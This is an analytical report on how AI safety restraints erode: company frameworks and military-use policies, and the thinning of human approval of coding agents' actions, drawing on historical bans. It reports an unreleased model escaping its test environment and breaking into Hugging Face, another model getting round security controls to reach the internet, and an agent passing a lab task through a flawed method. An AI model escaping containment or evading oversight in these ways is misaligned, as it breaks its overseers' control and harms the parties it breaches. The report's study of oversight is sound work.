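In the summer of 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, it had underestimated what the model could do. Separately, OpenAI found that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It paused work on Astra, put its largest training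 run on hold and announced on August 18 that it was rewriting its safety framework. It also made a new monitoring system mandatory for training its most capable models, which requires about 20 percent more computing.

The framework had worked in one sense, since OpenAI stopped when it thought a model might be Critical. But it required a halt only until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard, which OpenAI could write itself. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold and described stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI was following the framework, but how much the framework restrained it depends on how demanding those safeguards were.

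On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model from November until at least January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping AI development altogether but argues that companies need to slow down enough to steer safely. He said no incident had prompted the delay. In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security controls to reach the internet.

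Nine months after repealing its promise to pause, Anthropic paused, although the published text of its policy did not clearly require it to. Amodei said American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the policy's provision for a company with a clear lead probably did not apply. Because the delay was voluntary, Anthropic could end it more easily than one it had promised.

### Rules on military use

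OpenAI's usage policies once prohibited both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". In January 2024 the company rewrote them, dropping "military and warfare" but keeping a ban on using its products to develop or use weapons. It said the rewrite was meant to make the policies clearer. The deletion became widely known only when the news site The Intercept reported it. OpenAI then said that some national security work fit its mission, citing cybersecurity tools it was developing with a Pentagon research agency.

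Google adopted its pledge in 2018, after employees protested its work on a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. The pledge listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons, as well as surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. In February 2025 Google replaced its principles with a version that had no such list. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to build AI that supports national security. The new principles promise "appropriate human oversight", which is no more precise than the Pentagon's phrase.

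| Date | Change | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI drops its ban on "military and warfare" uses | Unannounced change |
| October 2024 | Anthropic turns its self-replication threshold into a checkpoint | Narrowed wording |
| February 2025 | Google removes its list of applications it would not pursue | Open repeal |
| April 2025 | OpenAI moves two forms of autonomy off its main list | Narrowed wording |
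| April 2025 | OpenAI allows weaker safeguards in response to a rival | Narrowed wording |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes more insiders from its security standard | Narrowed wording |
| February 2026 | Anthropic ends its unilateral promise to pause | Open repeal |
| July 2026 | Anthropic specifies that the pace of progress itself must double | Narrowed wording |

The two open repeals are formal abandonment rather than erosion, though Google's is less clear-cut because its post defended the new principles without drawing much attention to what had been removed. OpenAI's January 2024 change most closely resembles the history of the older bans, since the company kept a rule against weapons but removed the broader wording that had covered most other work for armed forces. The narrowed wordings vary, but all of them appeared in public documents with some explanation, so they resemble the published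 Parks memorandum on assassination more than the secret memoranda on torture. Publication let critics respond, but few people outside the field are likely to read a footnote about insiders.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Anthropic has also tried to hold a customer to its restraints. It asked the Pentagon for assurances that Anthropic's model, Claude, would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defense work.

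Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

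Anthropic lost the customer rather than reinterpret its limits, so the case does not show a company's restraint eroding. Under the majority's reasoning, the control that any supplier would need to enforce similar limits can itself count as a reason to exclude that supplier. If the Pentagon accepts no limits from its suppliers, restraint in its use of autonomous weapons depends more on Directive 3000.09, which the department interprets itself.

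### The argument from the older bans

Someone who expects AI restraints to go the way of the bans on assassination and torture can argue in three steps:

1. Those bans weakened where the wording was vague, the people they bound did the interpreting, the practice was secret, technology made it cheaper to act, and a threat felt urgent.
2. The restraints on autonomous AI have the same features.
3. Restraints with these features tend to weaken, so the restraints on AI probably will too.

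The first step is only partly true. All five features were present for assassination, but torture needed no new technology, and the ban on it was more precise than the ban on assassination. That precision helped the ban recover after officials broke it more than it stopped them from breaking it. Both cases also come from a history that people study because the restraints failed.

Vagueness carries over to AI better than some of the other features, and appears in phrases such as "strong argument", "sufficiently minimize" and "appropriate levels". Anthropic chose some of its vague wording deliberately, arguing that fixed lists of safeguards become outdated and are "overly rigid". That is a fair point about a fast-moving technology, but vague wording gives outsiders less to check. Exact thresholds would not solve the problem by themselves, since a company can still argue that its model falls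 just short of them.

The closest match with the earlier cases is that AI companies interpret their own rules. At Anthropic, one officer's duties include "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards and the leadership decides. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, for which Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis that the regulator was supposed to oversee. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. An AI company has even more freedom than the Justice Department had in 2002, because it can also rewrite the rule. However, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four outside organizations that will evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company,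 and Anthropic has a similar arrangement.

The secrecy that surrounded assassination and torture applies more to AI companies' conduct than to their rules. Anthropic publishes each version of its policy with the changes marked, which no administration did for its reading of the assassination ban. Outsiders can see much less of what happens inside the companies. After a dangerous OpenAI model broke into another company, the public learned from OpenAI itself that it had left the model unmonitored. In July 2026 Anthropic began requiring itself to disclose when it redacts a public risk report, but it also stopped promising the complete report to all staff with regular clearance, though at least 200 employees will see it.

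The comparison is less exact when it comes to technology. The drone was a new means of assassination, which was already forbidden, whereas restraints on AI apply to the technology itself. As agents improve, a company gains more by letting them work unsupervised, which puts pressure on it to check them less. Restraint can also become more expensive. Anthropic met its ASL-3 standard at reasonable cost but doubts that it could meet the higher levels alone. But technology can also make supervision cheaper, since automated monitors can read far more of an agent's output than people can.

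Fear can weaken or strengthen restraints on AI. After September 11, fear pushed almost entirely toward breaking the bans on assassination and torture. AI companies fear losing to rivals and to China, and both Google and Anthropic gave competition as a reason for loosening their rules. But many people at these companies also fear the systems they are building, and in 2026 that fear led OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay training.

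### Why the prediction may fail

The third step needs a mechanism as well as a resemblance. Barkett and colleagues try to supply one with the normalization of deviance, the process that Diane Vaughan found behind the Challenger disaster. They argue that competition has shifted the burden of proof onto people who urge caution, that each release without a catastrophe makes the next seem safer, that warnings fail to reach the people who decide, and that oversight has lost its independence. They infer this mostly from three industrial disasters and published accounts of AI companies, and they acknowledge that the disasters show how such drift works but not how often it ends in failure. OpenAI's unmonitored model fits their account well, because the company's staff apparently trusted a mistaken estimate rather than setting out to evade a rule. OpenAI's response fits less well, because the company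 imposed an expensive new safeguard within weeks.

The newness of the AI promises also complicates the comparison with the ban on torture, which had years of training and professional habit behind it. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause after less than two and a half years, before the promise faced its hardest test. The company wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers stop while careless ones go ahead, had "not yet arisen". Young rules like this may weaken more easily because they rest on little habit, but some of the early revisions may also be ordinary corrections by people who had never written such a policy before.

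Competition between companies has no close parallel in the history of the CIA, which had no rival agency that could recruit its staff by promising not to torture. Amodei argues that competition can lead companies to raise their safety standards. He tells new employees to let the firms they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those firms then take an interest. His evidence is his own experience, and he has an obvious stake in the claim. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, which gives the claim some support. Exceptions tied to rivals' conduct then appeared in all three companies' policies, so competition seems able to spread both the rules and the exceptions to them.

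If AI restraints weaken, they may do so differently from the older bans. Repealing the assassination ban risked a scandal, so officials reinterpreted it instead. A company can repeal a voluntary policy with a board vote and a blog post. Quiet reinterpretation should therefore be most tempting where open repeal is difficult, for example where a law requires a company to follow its published framework or where customers and staff joined because of a particular promise.

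The most serious objection is that loosening a restraint can be correct. If a company sets a threshold without knowing whether models at that level are dangerous, and later learns that they are harmless, keeping the old rule protects nobody. Anthropic defended its 2024 change on self-replication in roughly this way, and it may have been right. It did not make this argument when it ended its promise to pause. It used biological weapons as its example, and wrote that its models passed most of the quick tests and that it could "no longer make a strong argument that risks are low".

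## How human approval of AI actions thins out with use

Company safety frameworks govern decisions that a few executives make a few times a year. A far more common restraint on AI agents is a prompt on a programmer's screen. Partway through a task, the agent stops and asks a person whether it may run a command, change a file or connect to a website. The restraint is informal because the person can usually switch the prompts off. Most of the evidence about how people use them comes from programming, where agents spread early.

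### From every step to none

Approving an action properly means understanding what it will do, judging whether the task needs it and considering what would happen if it went wrong. The approval prompt may not give enough information for any of this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run setup.py, which looks routine, though approving it authorizes whatever code the file contains. Checking the finished program doesn't make up for a careless approval. Wu, Wermke and colleagues point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) that a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose secrets, without leaving a trace in the code.

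People relax approval in several ways:

| Arrangement | What the person decides | What can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each step | Whether this action may go ahead | A harmful request among many routine ones |
| Approval of a class | Whether all actions of one kind, or in one place, may go ahead | A harmful action that fits the class |
| Approval by default | Whether to turn the prompts off | Anything the person doesn't happen to see |
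| Review afterwards | Whether to keep the result | Damage already done, or a bad method behind a good-looking result |

President Bush moved from approving each step to approving a class of actions when he let the CIA add names to its target list without asking him again. For an AI agent, approving a class of actions can be sensible. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that letting its coding agent, Claude Code, act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated workspace, cut approval prompts by 84 percent. The sandbox protects the user only if someone has set it up correctly. An "always allow" button needs no setup, but each click also permits actions in later situations that the user has not thought about.

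### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions. People with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. The default setting at the time required approval of each action, so some of these people may just have been changing it to suit their preferences. The data also cover only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

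More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users may still be overseeing the agent by watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong.

The figures are consistent with that reading but don't establish it. Users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing a request, so they have to interrupt it, and interruptions could rise without any increase in attention. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, classified by Claude, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Stopping a dangerous action is not among the common reasons Anthropic lists. In the survey by Wu and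 colleagues, 65 percent of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 34 percent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Experienced users do seem to supervise, but mostly to check that the agent is doing the job they wanted.

Anthropic also looked at companies that build their own agents on its models. People were involved in some way in 87 percent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones, which are harder to check. Involvement fell because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

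### Whether anyone is reading

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported in August 2026 that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier company figure of 93 percent. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless. Anthropic notes that users reject 39 percent of plans, compared with 3 percent of action requests, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But people also reject plans as a matter of taste, so the gap is only a rough sign of attention.

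Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they thought was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers who saw the planted command early in a session caught it about 17 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

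This is the most direct measurement of approval weakening with use, and it comes from a company that was promoting an automated replacement. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a mistake would not have damaged their own files, so people may be more careful on real projects. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline within a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the command, and the people who got through 50 prompts may have been approving quickly from the beginning.

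Salerno and colleagues, a group of university researchers, found a similar pattern when they interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 33.6 percent said they had become less careful with requests over time, and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. Almost half said they read requests carefully. One interviewee said that reviewing each request defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something."

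Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven kinds of agent action, from using the internet to reading files that contain secrets. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure for the rest was 67 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

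Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more unexamined approvals than other developers for six of the seven kinds of action. These are self-reports from volunteers at one point in time, so they can't show that anyone's habits changed. Wu and colleagues also looked for evidence that people make up for granting agents more autonomy by examining their requests more closely, and found none.

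Careless approval sometimes leads to problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 problem reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. Because people don't file reports when things go well, these numbers don't measure how much automatic approval raises the risk.

### Checking the work afterwards

A person who stops approving steps may still review the result. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own large technology company, in July and August 2025. The developers rarely watched agents work. Most set limits beforehand, planned with the agent and reviewed its output. They took shortcuts in the review, such as assuming that the agent had followed its stated plan or that code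 was correct because it had passed its tests. One developer still read and approved every line. Others let agents work freely on prototypes, which is reasonable if nobody will depend on the result.

People who review only an agent's results can miss errors in how it reached them. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes scientists in a computational biology laboratory testing agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The scientists discovered the error only when they went back through the agent's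 steps.

Retracing steps takes time, though. Passi and Singh mention a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Their fieldwork shows how review afterwards can fail even when specialists do it, but it doesn't measure whether reviewers become less attentive with practice.

### Why attention fades

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer." They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when they have to step in. They add that companies may train models on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, this training could teach agents to write confident,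 easily skimmed summaries, which would make careful review even rarer.

Mitchell and colleagues review other people's research and offer the training loop as a possibility, without evidence that it has happened. They also combine two problems that need different remedies. A break may restore attention that drops after 50 prompts, but it will not restore skills that fade over months of delegation. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The difference is real, but the rise in interruptions among experienced users may reflect some adaptation.

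Eric Brandwine, a vice president in Amazon's security division, made a similar argument in June 2026. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports that he compared people who approve agents' actions to emergency room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but to fewer after weeks of false ones. Reviewers do a good job at first, he said, then an okay job, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job." He relied on experience and analogy and offered no data. Amazon prefers fixed limits on what agents can do, and it holds whoever deployed an agent responsible for the results.

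Three months earlier, Amazon had required additional reviews by senior engineers for changes made with AI's help, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. The requirement followed four high-severity incidents on its retail website in a week, which Roytburg (2026) reported in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. Amazon said that only one directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice which an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The added reviews don't contradict Brandwine, because examining a finished change is quite different from clicking through hundreds of prompts.

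Brandwine calls the problem normalization of deviance, Diane Vaughan's term for the process behind the Challenger disaster. Barkett and colleagues trace it in AI companies to production pressure, false assurance from prior success, warnings that don't reach decision-makers and the loss of independent oversight. Their historical examples support this well, especially Challenger on false assurance. At Three Mile Island, the nuclear plant that partly melted down in 1979, operators had learned to handle minor anomalies informally because they couldn't treat each one as a crisis, much as users do with permission prompts. On Boeing's 737 MAX, engineers gradually gave a minor piece of flight software more power and let it depend on a single sensor, and each change was assessed as acceptable.

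The AI examples are weaker. They consist mostly of resignations by safety researchers, revisions of company policies and models that pass tests but later behave badly. Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof" and that the same events could show organizations learning. To tell the difference, they propose checking whether policy revisions follow new safety information or competitors' moves. The record is mixed. OpenAI wrote a clause that lets it weaken safeguards if a rival does, but it made monitoring mandatory after one of its models broke into another company.

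Normalization of deviance also explains a careless click less well than Brandwine suggests. NASA's engineers studied each sign of damage at length and reasoned their way to accepting it, whereas a developer who approves a fiftieth command without reading it has not considered the risk. The familiar tendency to ignore repeated warnings is enough to explain that lapse. Normalization of deviance better describes a team that turns off the approval prompts permanently because months have passed without trouble.

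### Ten thousand runs without a failure

How much safety does such a clean record demonstrate? Suppose an agent has completed 10,000 runs without a failure, and that each run has the same chance *p* of failing, independently of the others. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − *p*)^10,000. The highest failure rate compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance equal to 5 percent:

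(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,300.

At that rate, a million runs would produce about 300 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but no one can tell which from the clean record. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure. A developer who has approved 50 commands without harm can rule out only failure rates above about 6 percent.

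The calculation can also make the agent look more reliable than it is, because it assumes that someone would have noticed any failure. If people notice only one failure in ten, 10,000 apparently clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of about 1 in 330, or 3,000 failures in a million runs. The agent that measured one fly would have counted as a success. The record also applies only to the same agent doing the same kind of work. When a company installs a new model or gives the agent harder tasks, the old runs are much weaker evidence about the next one, though users may feel just as reassured.

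### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known claim about approval times comes from an investigation published in April 2024 by the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants in the early weeks of the war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a strike, mainly to make sure the target was a man. According to the investigation, the army knew that about 10 percent of the system's identifications were wrong.

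The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It said its databases and software are tools for analysts, who must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

The denial concerns what the system did and what the rules required, but leaves open how long analysts spent on each target. Both accounts could be partly true if the rules required an independent check but officers under pressure only glanced at each file. The testimony is anonymous and describes one period of one war. Records of when each analyst opened and approved a file would be far better evidence than either account. If the figure is right, one officer could approve 180 targets an hour, and checking only that the target was a man would not have caught a man whom the system had wrongly marked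 as a militant. The Pentagon's rule for autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't set a minimum review time either.

Anthropic's experiment can't show what an officer would do, because a paid tester risks nothing, while an officer may be deciding whether a family dies. But Wu and colleagues found that developers of safety-critical systems took no extra care, so high stakes may not be enough to keep people attentive.

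### The case for asking less often

Defenders of automatic approval argue that constant prompts were never good oversight. A person who has to answer hundreds of routine questions can't think seriously about the few that matter, so it may be safer for software to screen every action and refer selected decisions to a person. Developers seem to want something like this. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57 percent wanted it to check when instructions were ambiguous.

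Anthropic's experiment supports the argument. The company's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands (89 percent), and its performance didn't decline during long sessions. Testers caught only 6 commands that auto mode would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. On this evidence, having a tired person review commands as well adds almost nothing.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is less convincing, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25 percent more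 code changes.

How well selective review works depends a good deal on who selects the actions to review, and letting users write their own rules in advance seems to work less well than either approval of each action or automated review. In an experiment by Yan, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. As Salerno and colleagues summarize the results, the users' own rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", so the decisions came back to them as prompts, and a person explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

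On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and publicly explained why. Human approval had already weakened by then, because many users had stopped reading the approval prompts. Anthropic cited this inattention as a reason to stop requiring approval. The reasoning may well be sound in this case, since auto mode performed better in Anthropic's tests. But the same argument could be used to drop any safeguard that people have neglected, including one that fewer and clearer prompts might have fixed.

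Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, and the agent doesn't find another way forward, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. The user then has to judge some of the agent's most doubtful requests, possibly after not following its work for hours.

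## Warning signs that a restraint is eroding

When the first torture memorandum leaked in June 2004, CIA interrogators had been relying on its reasoning for almost two years. A warning sign is most useful before the damage is done, so it matters when each one first appeared in the histories of the assassination and torture bans, and who could have noticed it.

### Eight signs

Eight warning signs stand out in those histories, and the first two draw on *How Norms Die*. Each needs a rule for what counts as an instance of it, because someone who expects decay can see it in almost any change of policy.

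1. Decision-makers discuss an option that the rule used to exclude. This counts when a person with authority to act receives the option as a proposal, in writing or at a recorded meeting. A hypothetical in a training course doesn't count.
2. "Never" becomes "unless". A document or official statement attaches a condition to a prohibition that had none.
3. A new name replaces the forbidden word. Officials adopt a new term for an act that they or their predecessors had called by the rule's own word.
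4. The people bound by a rule interpret it and keep the interpretation from those the rule protects and from the legislature.
5. People seek protection from blame before they act, such as a promise not to prosecute. An ordinary request for legal advice doesn't count.
6. An exception has no end date, or officials keep renewing a temporary one without new evidence.
7. Approval moves down the hierarchy while the number of cases rises. Both must happen over the same period.
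8. Decision-makers bypass objectors. They go ahead without consulting someone whose job includes reviewing the act, or without answering that person's objection. Overruling an objector with written reasons doesn't count.

Definitions like these reduce disagreement but don't eliminate it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) applied a written codebook to successive versions of AI companies' safety frameworks, then had two other language models recode a sample of fifty commitments. Their agreement with Zhu's codes on whether a change was material was at least 0.94, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement on whether the company had announced the change was only about 0.6, mostly because of disagreements over vague announcements. Two observers should therefore agree more easily that a rule has gained an "unless" than that someone has properly answered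 an objection.

| Sign | Assassination ban | Torture ban | Who could see it then | What would show it in an AI company or ministry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded option discussed | 1983–84: proposal to train Lebanese teams to strike at terrorists | November 2001: CIA draft on a necessity defense for torturers | Officials and lawyers involved | Minutes list skipping a required test as an option |
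| "Never" becomes "unless" | 1983–84: CIA counsel exempts counterterrorism | 2001–02: necessity and presidential war powers | Insiders; the public in 1989 and 2004 | A policy lets safeguards drop if a rival's do |
| New name | 1984: "neutralize" | After September 2001: "enhanced interrogation" | Newspaper readers in 1984; at first only insiders for torture | "Supervised" comes to mean that only software watched |
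| Secret interpretation | 1983–84: CIA counsel's opinion | August 2002: Justice Department memoranda | A few lawyers and officials | Internal guidance redefines a published threshold |
| Protection sought in advance | About 1984: secret directive promises operatives legal protection | July 2002: CIA has asked for a promise not to prosecute | White House and agency lawyers | Staff ask for indemnity before switching off a check |
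| No end date | September 2001: CIA may keep adding names | 1994, in Israel: permission for a few months, repeatedly renewed | Ministers and senior officials | A waiver for one launch is still in force at the next |
| Approval down, volume up | 2002 for delegation, 2008 for volume | 2002–04: techniques used on 17 prisoners without headquarters' approval | Outsiders could count strikes; only insiders knew who approved them | Junior staff or software approve a growing number of actions |
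| Objectors bypassed | 1984: Casey ignores his deputy | 2002: the CIA goes on after the FBI withdraws | Colleagues of the objectors | Safety staff learn of a release after the decision |

The signs are of little use for predicting how quickly a restraint will erode. Six of the eight had appeared in the assassination case by about 1984, eighteen years before the first drone strike away from a conventional battlefield. In the torture case, most of the same signs appeared within nine months.

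### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can spot some warning signs by comparing published texts. Trenta points out that Reagan's intelligence order of December 1981, unlike Carter's, did not require intelligence activities to be proper, only to avoid explicit illegality. Outsiders can also watch for changes in vocabulary. In the mid-1980s, William Casey and George Shultz argued in speeches for pre-emptive action against terrorists without calling it assassination. Much later, outsiders could count drone strikes from press reports.

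Outsiders could see much less of the secret prisons. In both cases, only officials could see several of the earliest signs: the discussion of an excluded option, the request for protection, the secret opinion and the treatment of objectors. By the time outsiders can see that a practice has grown, insiders have usually settled whether to allow it. An AI company's employees would likewise see most of the signs before its customers or regulators did.

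### A restraint that held

These warning signs come from two restraints that failed, so it is fairer to test them against one that survived attacks by powerful people. One example is the restraint on using nuclear weapons, which the political scientist Nina Tannenwald analyzed as a "nuclear taboo" in 1999. No state has exploded a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945. Yet the Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?* notes that the United States and the Soviet Union deployed short-range tactical weapons and made extensive plans to use them.

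The taboo on using atomic weapons looked fragile in 1953. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Special Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) records that on March 31 President Eisenhower raised the use of atomic weapons in the Korean War. He admitted there were few good tactical targets but thought using the weapons would be worthwhile if it brought a substantial victory and a line across the waist of the peninsula. He and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed completely that the "tabu" on atomic weapons "would have to be destroyed". At another meeting, according to minutes published by the U.S. State Department, Eisenhower suggested that atomic weapons might be cheaper than conventional ones against enemy dugouts.

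In December 1953, Dulles told the council that the British and French had shown "very stubborn resistance" to American suggestions about "normalizing the use of atomic weapons", according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 174th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953). The memorandum also says that Winston Churchill opposed using the weapons even in Korea unless the UN allies agreed beforehand, but that in a last talk with Eisenhower he seemed more worried about an announcement than about the plans themselves. In 1956 Eisenhower approved a policy paragraph with an added sentence about presidential authorization "given in advance", according to The President and the Bomb's *NSC 5602/1 Basic National Security Policy*.

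An observer checking for the eight signs would have concluded that the restraint was eroding. Senior officials were discussing the option it ruled out and naming conditions under which they would take it. They were setting policy in secret, and by 1956 they were providing for advance approval. Their hostility to the restraint was at least as open as Shultz's in 1984, when he told a White House meeting that the administration should stop fearing "technicalities" and act against terrorists.

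Other warning signs were missing, since officials called atomic weapons by their name and the minutes show nobody asking for protection from blame. Eisenhower and Dulles also didn't bypass the objectors. Dulles conceded in March that world opinion made it impossible to use the bomb at that time, and after the allies resisted in December, Eisenhower proposed talks between the American and British chiefs of staff. Whatever authority Eisenhower gave in advance, no atomic weapons were used, so delegation should count as a warning sign only when the number of uses rises with it.

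This suggests that talk about breaking a rule is weaker evidence of erosion than steps to keep its defenders from interfering. One case can't establish that, and the absence of a request for legal protection may mean little, because officials who used atomic weapons faced no statute like the one against torture. Besides the taboo, fear of Soviet retaliation also restrained the allies, who in turn restrained the United States.

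The alarm might also have been correct, even though the restraint survived. The restraint on using nuclear weapons was only eight years old in 1953, and Eurozine's *Will the ‘nuclear taboo’ survive?* summarizes Tannenwald's view that states, civil society and international institutions took years to stigmatize the bomb. Eisenhower's officials may have come close to breaking a restraint that later grew stronger.

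The value of a warning sign depends on how often it also appears in restraints that hold. Nobody has collected the real numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose that 10 of 100 restraints will collapse within a decade. A common sign, such as discussion of an excluded option, appears in 9 of those 10 but also in 36 of the 90 that hold, so only 20 percent of the restraints that show it collapse. A rarer sign, such as bypassing people who object, might appear in 6 of the 10 and in only 4 of the 90. It is absent from four of the collapses, but 60 percent of the restraints that show it collapse. The common sign is useful for deciding where to look, but an accusation should wait for the rarer one.

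Scholars sometimes disagree about what a visible warning sign means. President Vladimir Putin threatened anyone who interfered with his invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022, with consequences they had never seen, and three days later he ordered Russia's nuclear forces to a higher level of readiness. Podvig (2026), in *The limits of nuclear threats*, reports that condemnation was almost universal and that Russian officials then denied any plan to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. CISAC's *Russia’s invasion of Ukraine has eroded the nuclear taboo* treats the threats as damaging to the norm. World Politics Review's *The War in Ukraine May Actually Be Strengthening the Nuclear Taboo* raises the opposite possibility and reports that a panel of specialists gave varied answers.

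The restraint on using nuclear weapons is also under new pressure. *Emerging Risks and Declining Norms in the Age of Technological Innovation*, by Tannenwald, Acton and Vaynman, describes an emerging era of multiple nuclear powers and technological arms races. In August 2026, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* reported a change in American planning that would revive the 1950s idea of limited nuclear war. The restraint has held for 81 years, but it may not remain a good example of one that survives.

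### Erosion or learning

Some rules should be dropped, and people who drop a useless rule may show several of the eight signs. Suppose two companies use AI agents to clean up old customer records and require a person to approve every deletion. Both companies drop that requirement in July.

In January, the first company had published its conditions for ending human approval. An outside tester would plant 1,000 wrongful deletions among the real ones, and an automated check would have to block at least 990 of them and do better than the human reviewers. The company also promised to bring the reviewers back if the check fell below that level in any later quarterly test. The check blocked 994, the tester published the result, and the company announced the end of human approval. The other company set no standard and switched approval off in July after observing that its agent had made 10,000 deletions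 without a serious complaint.

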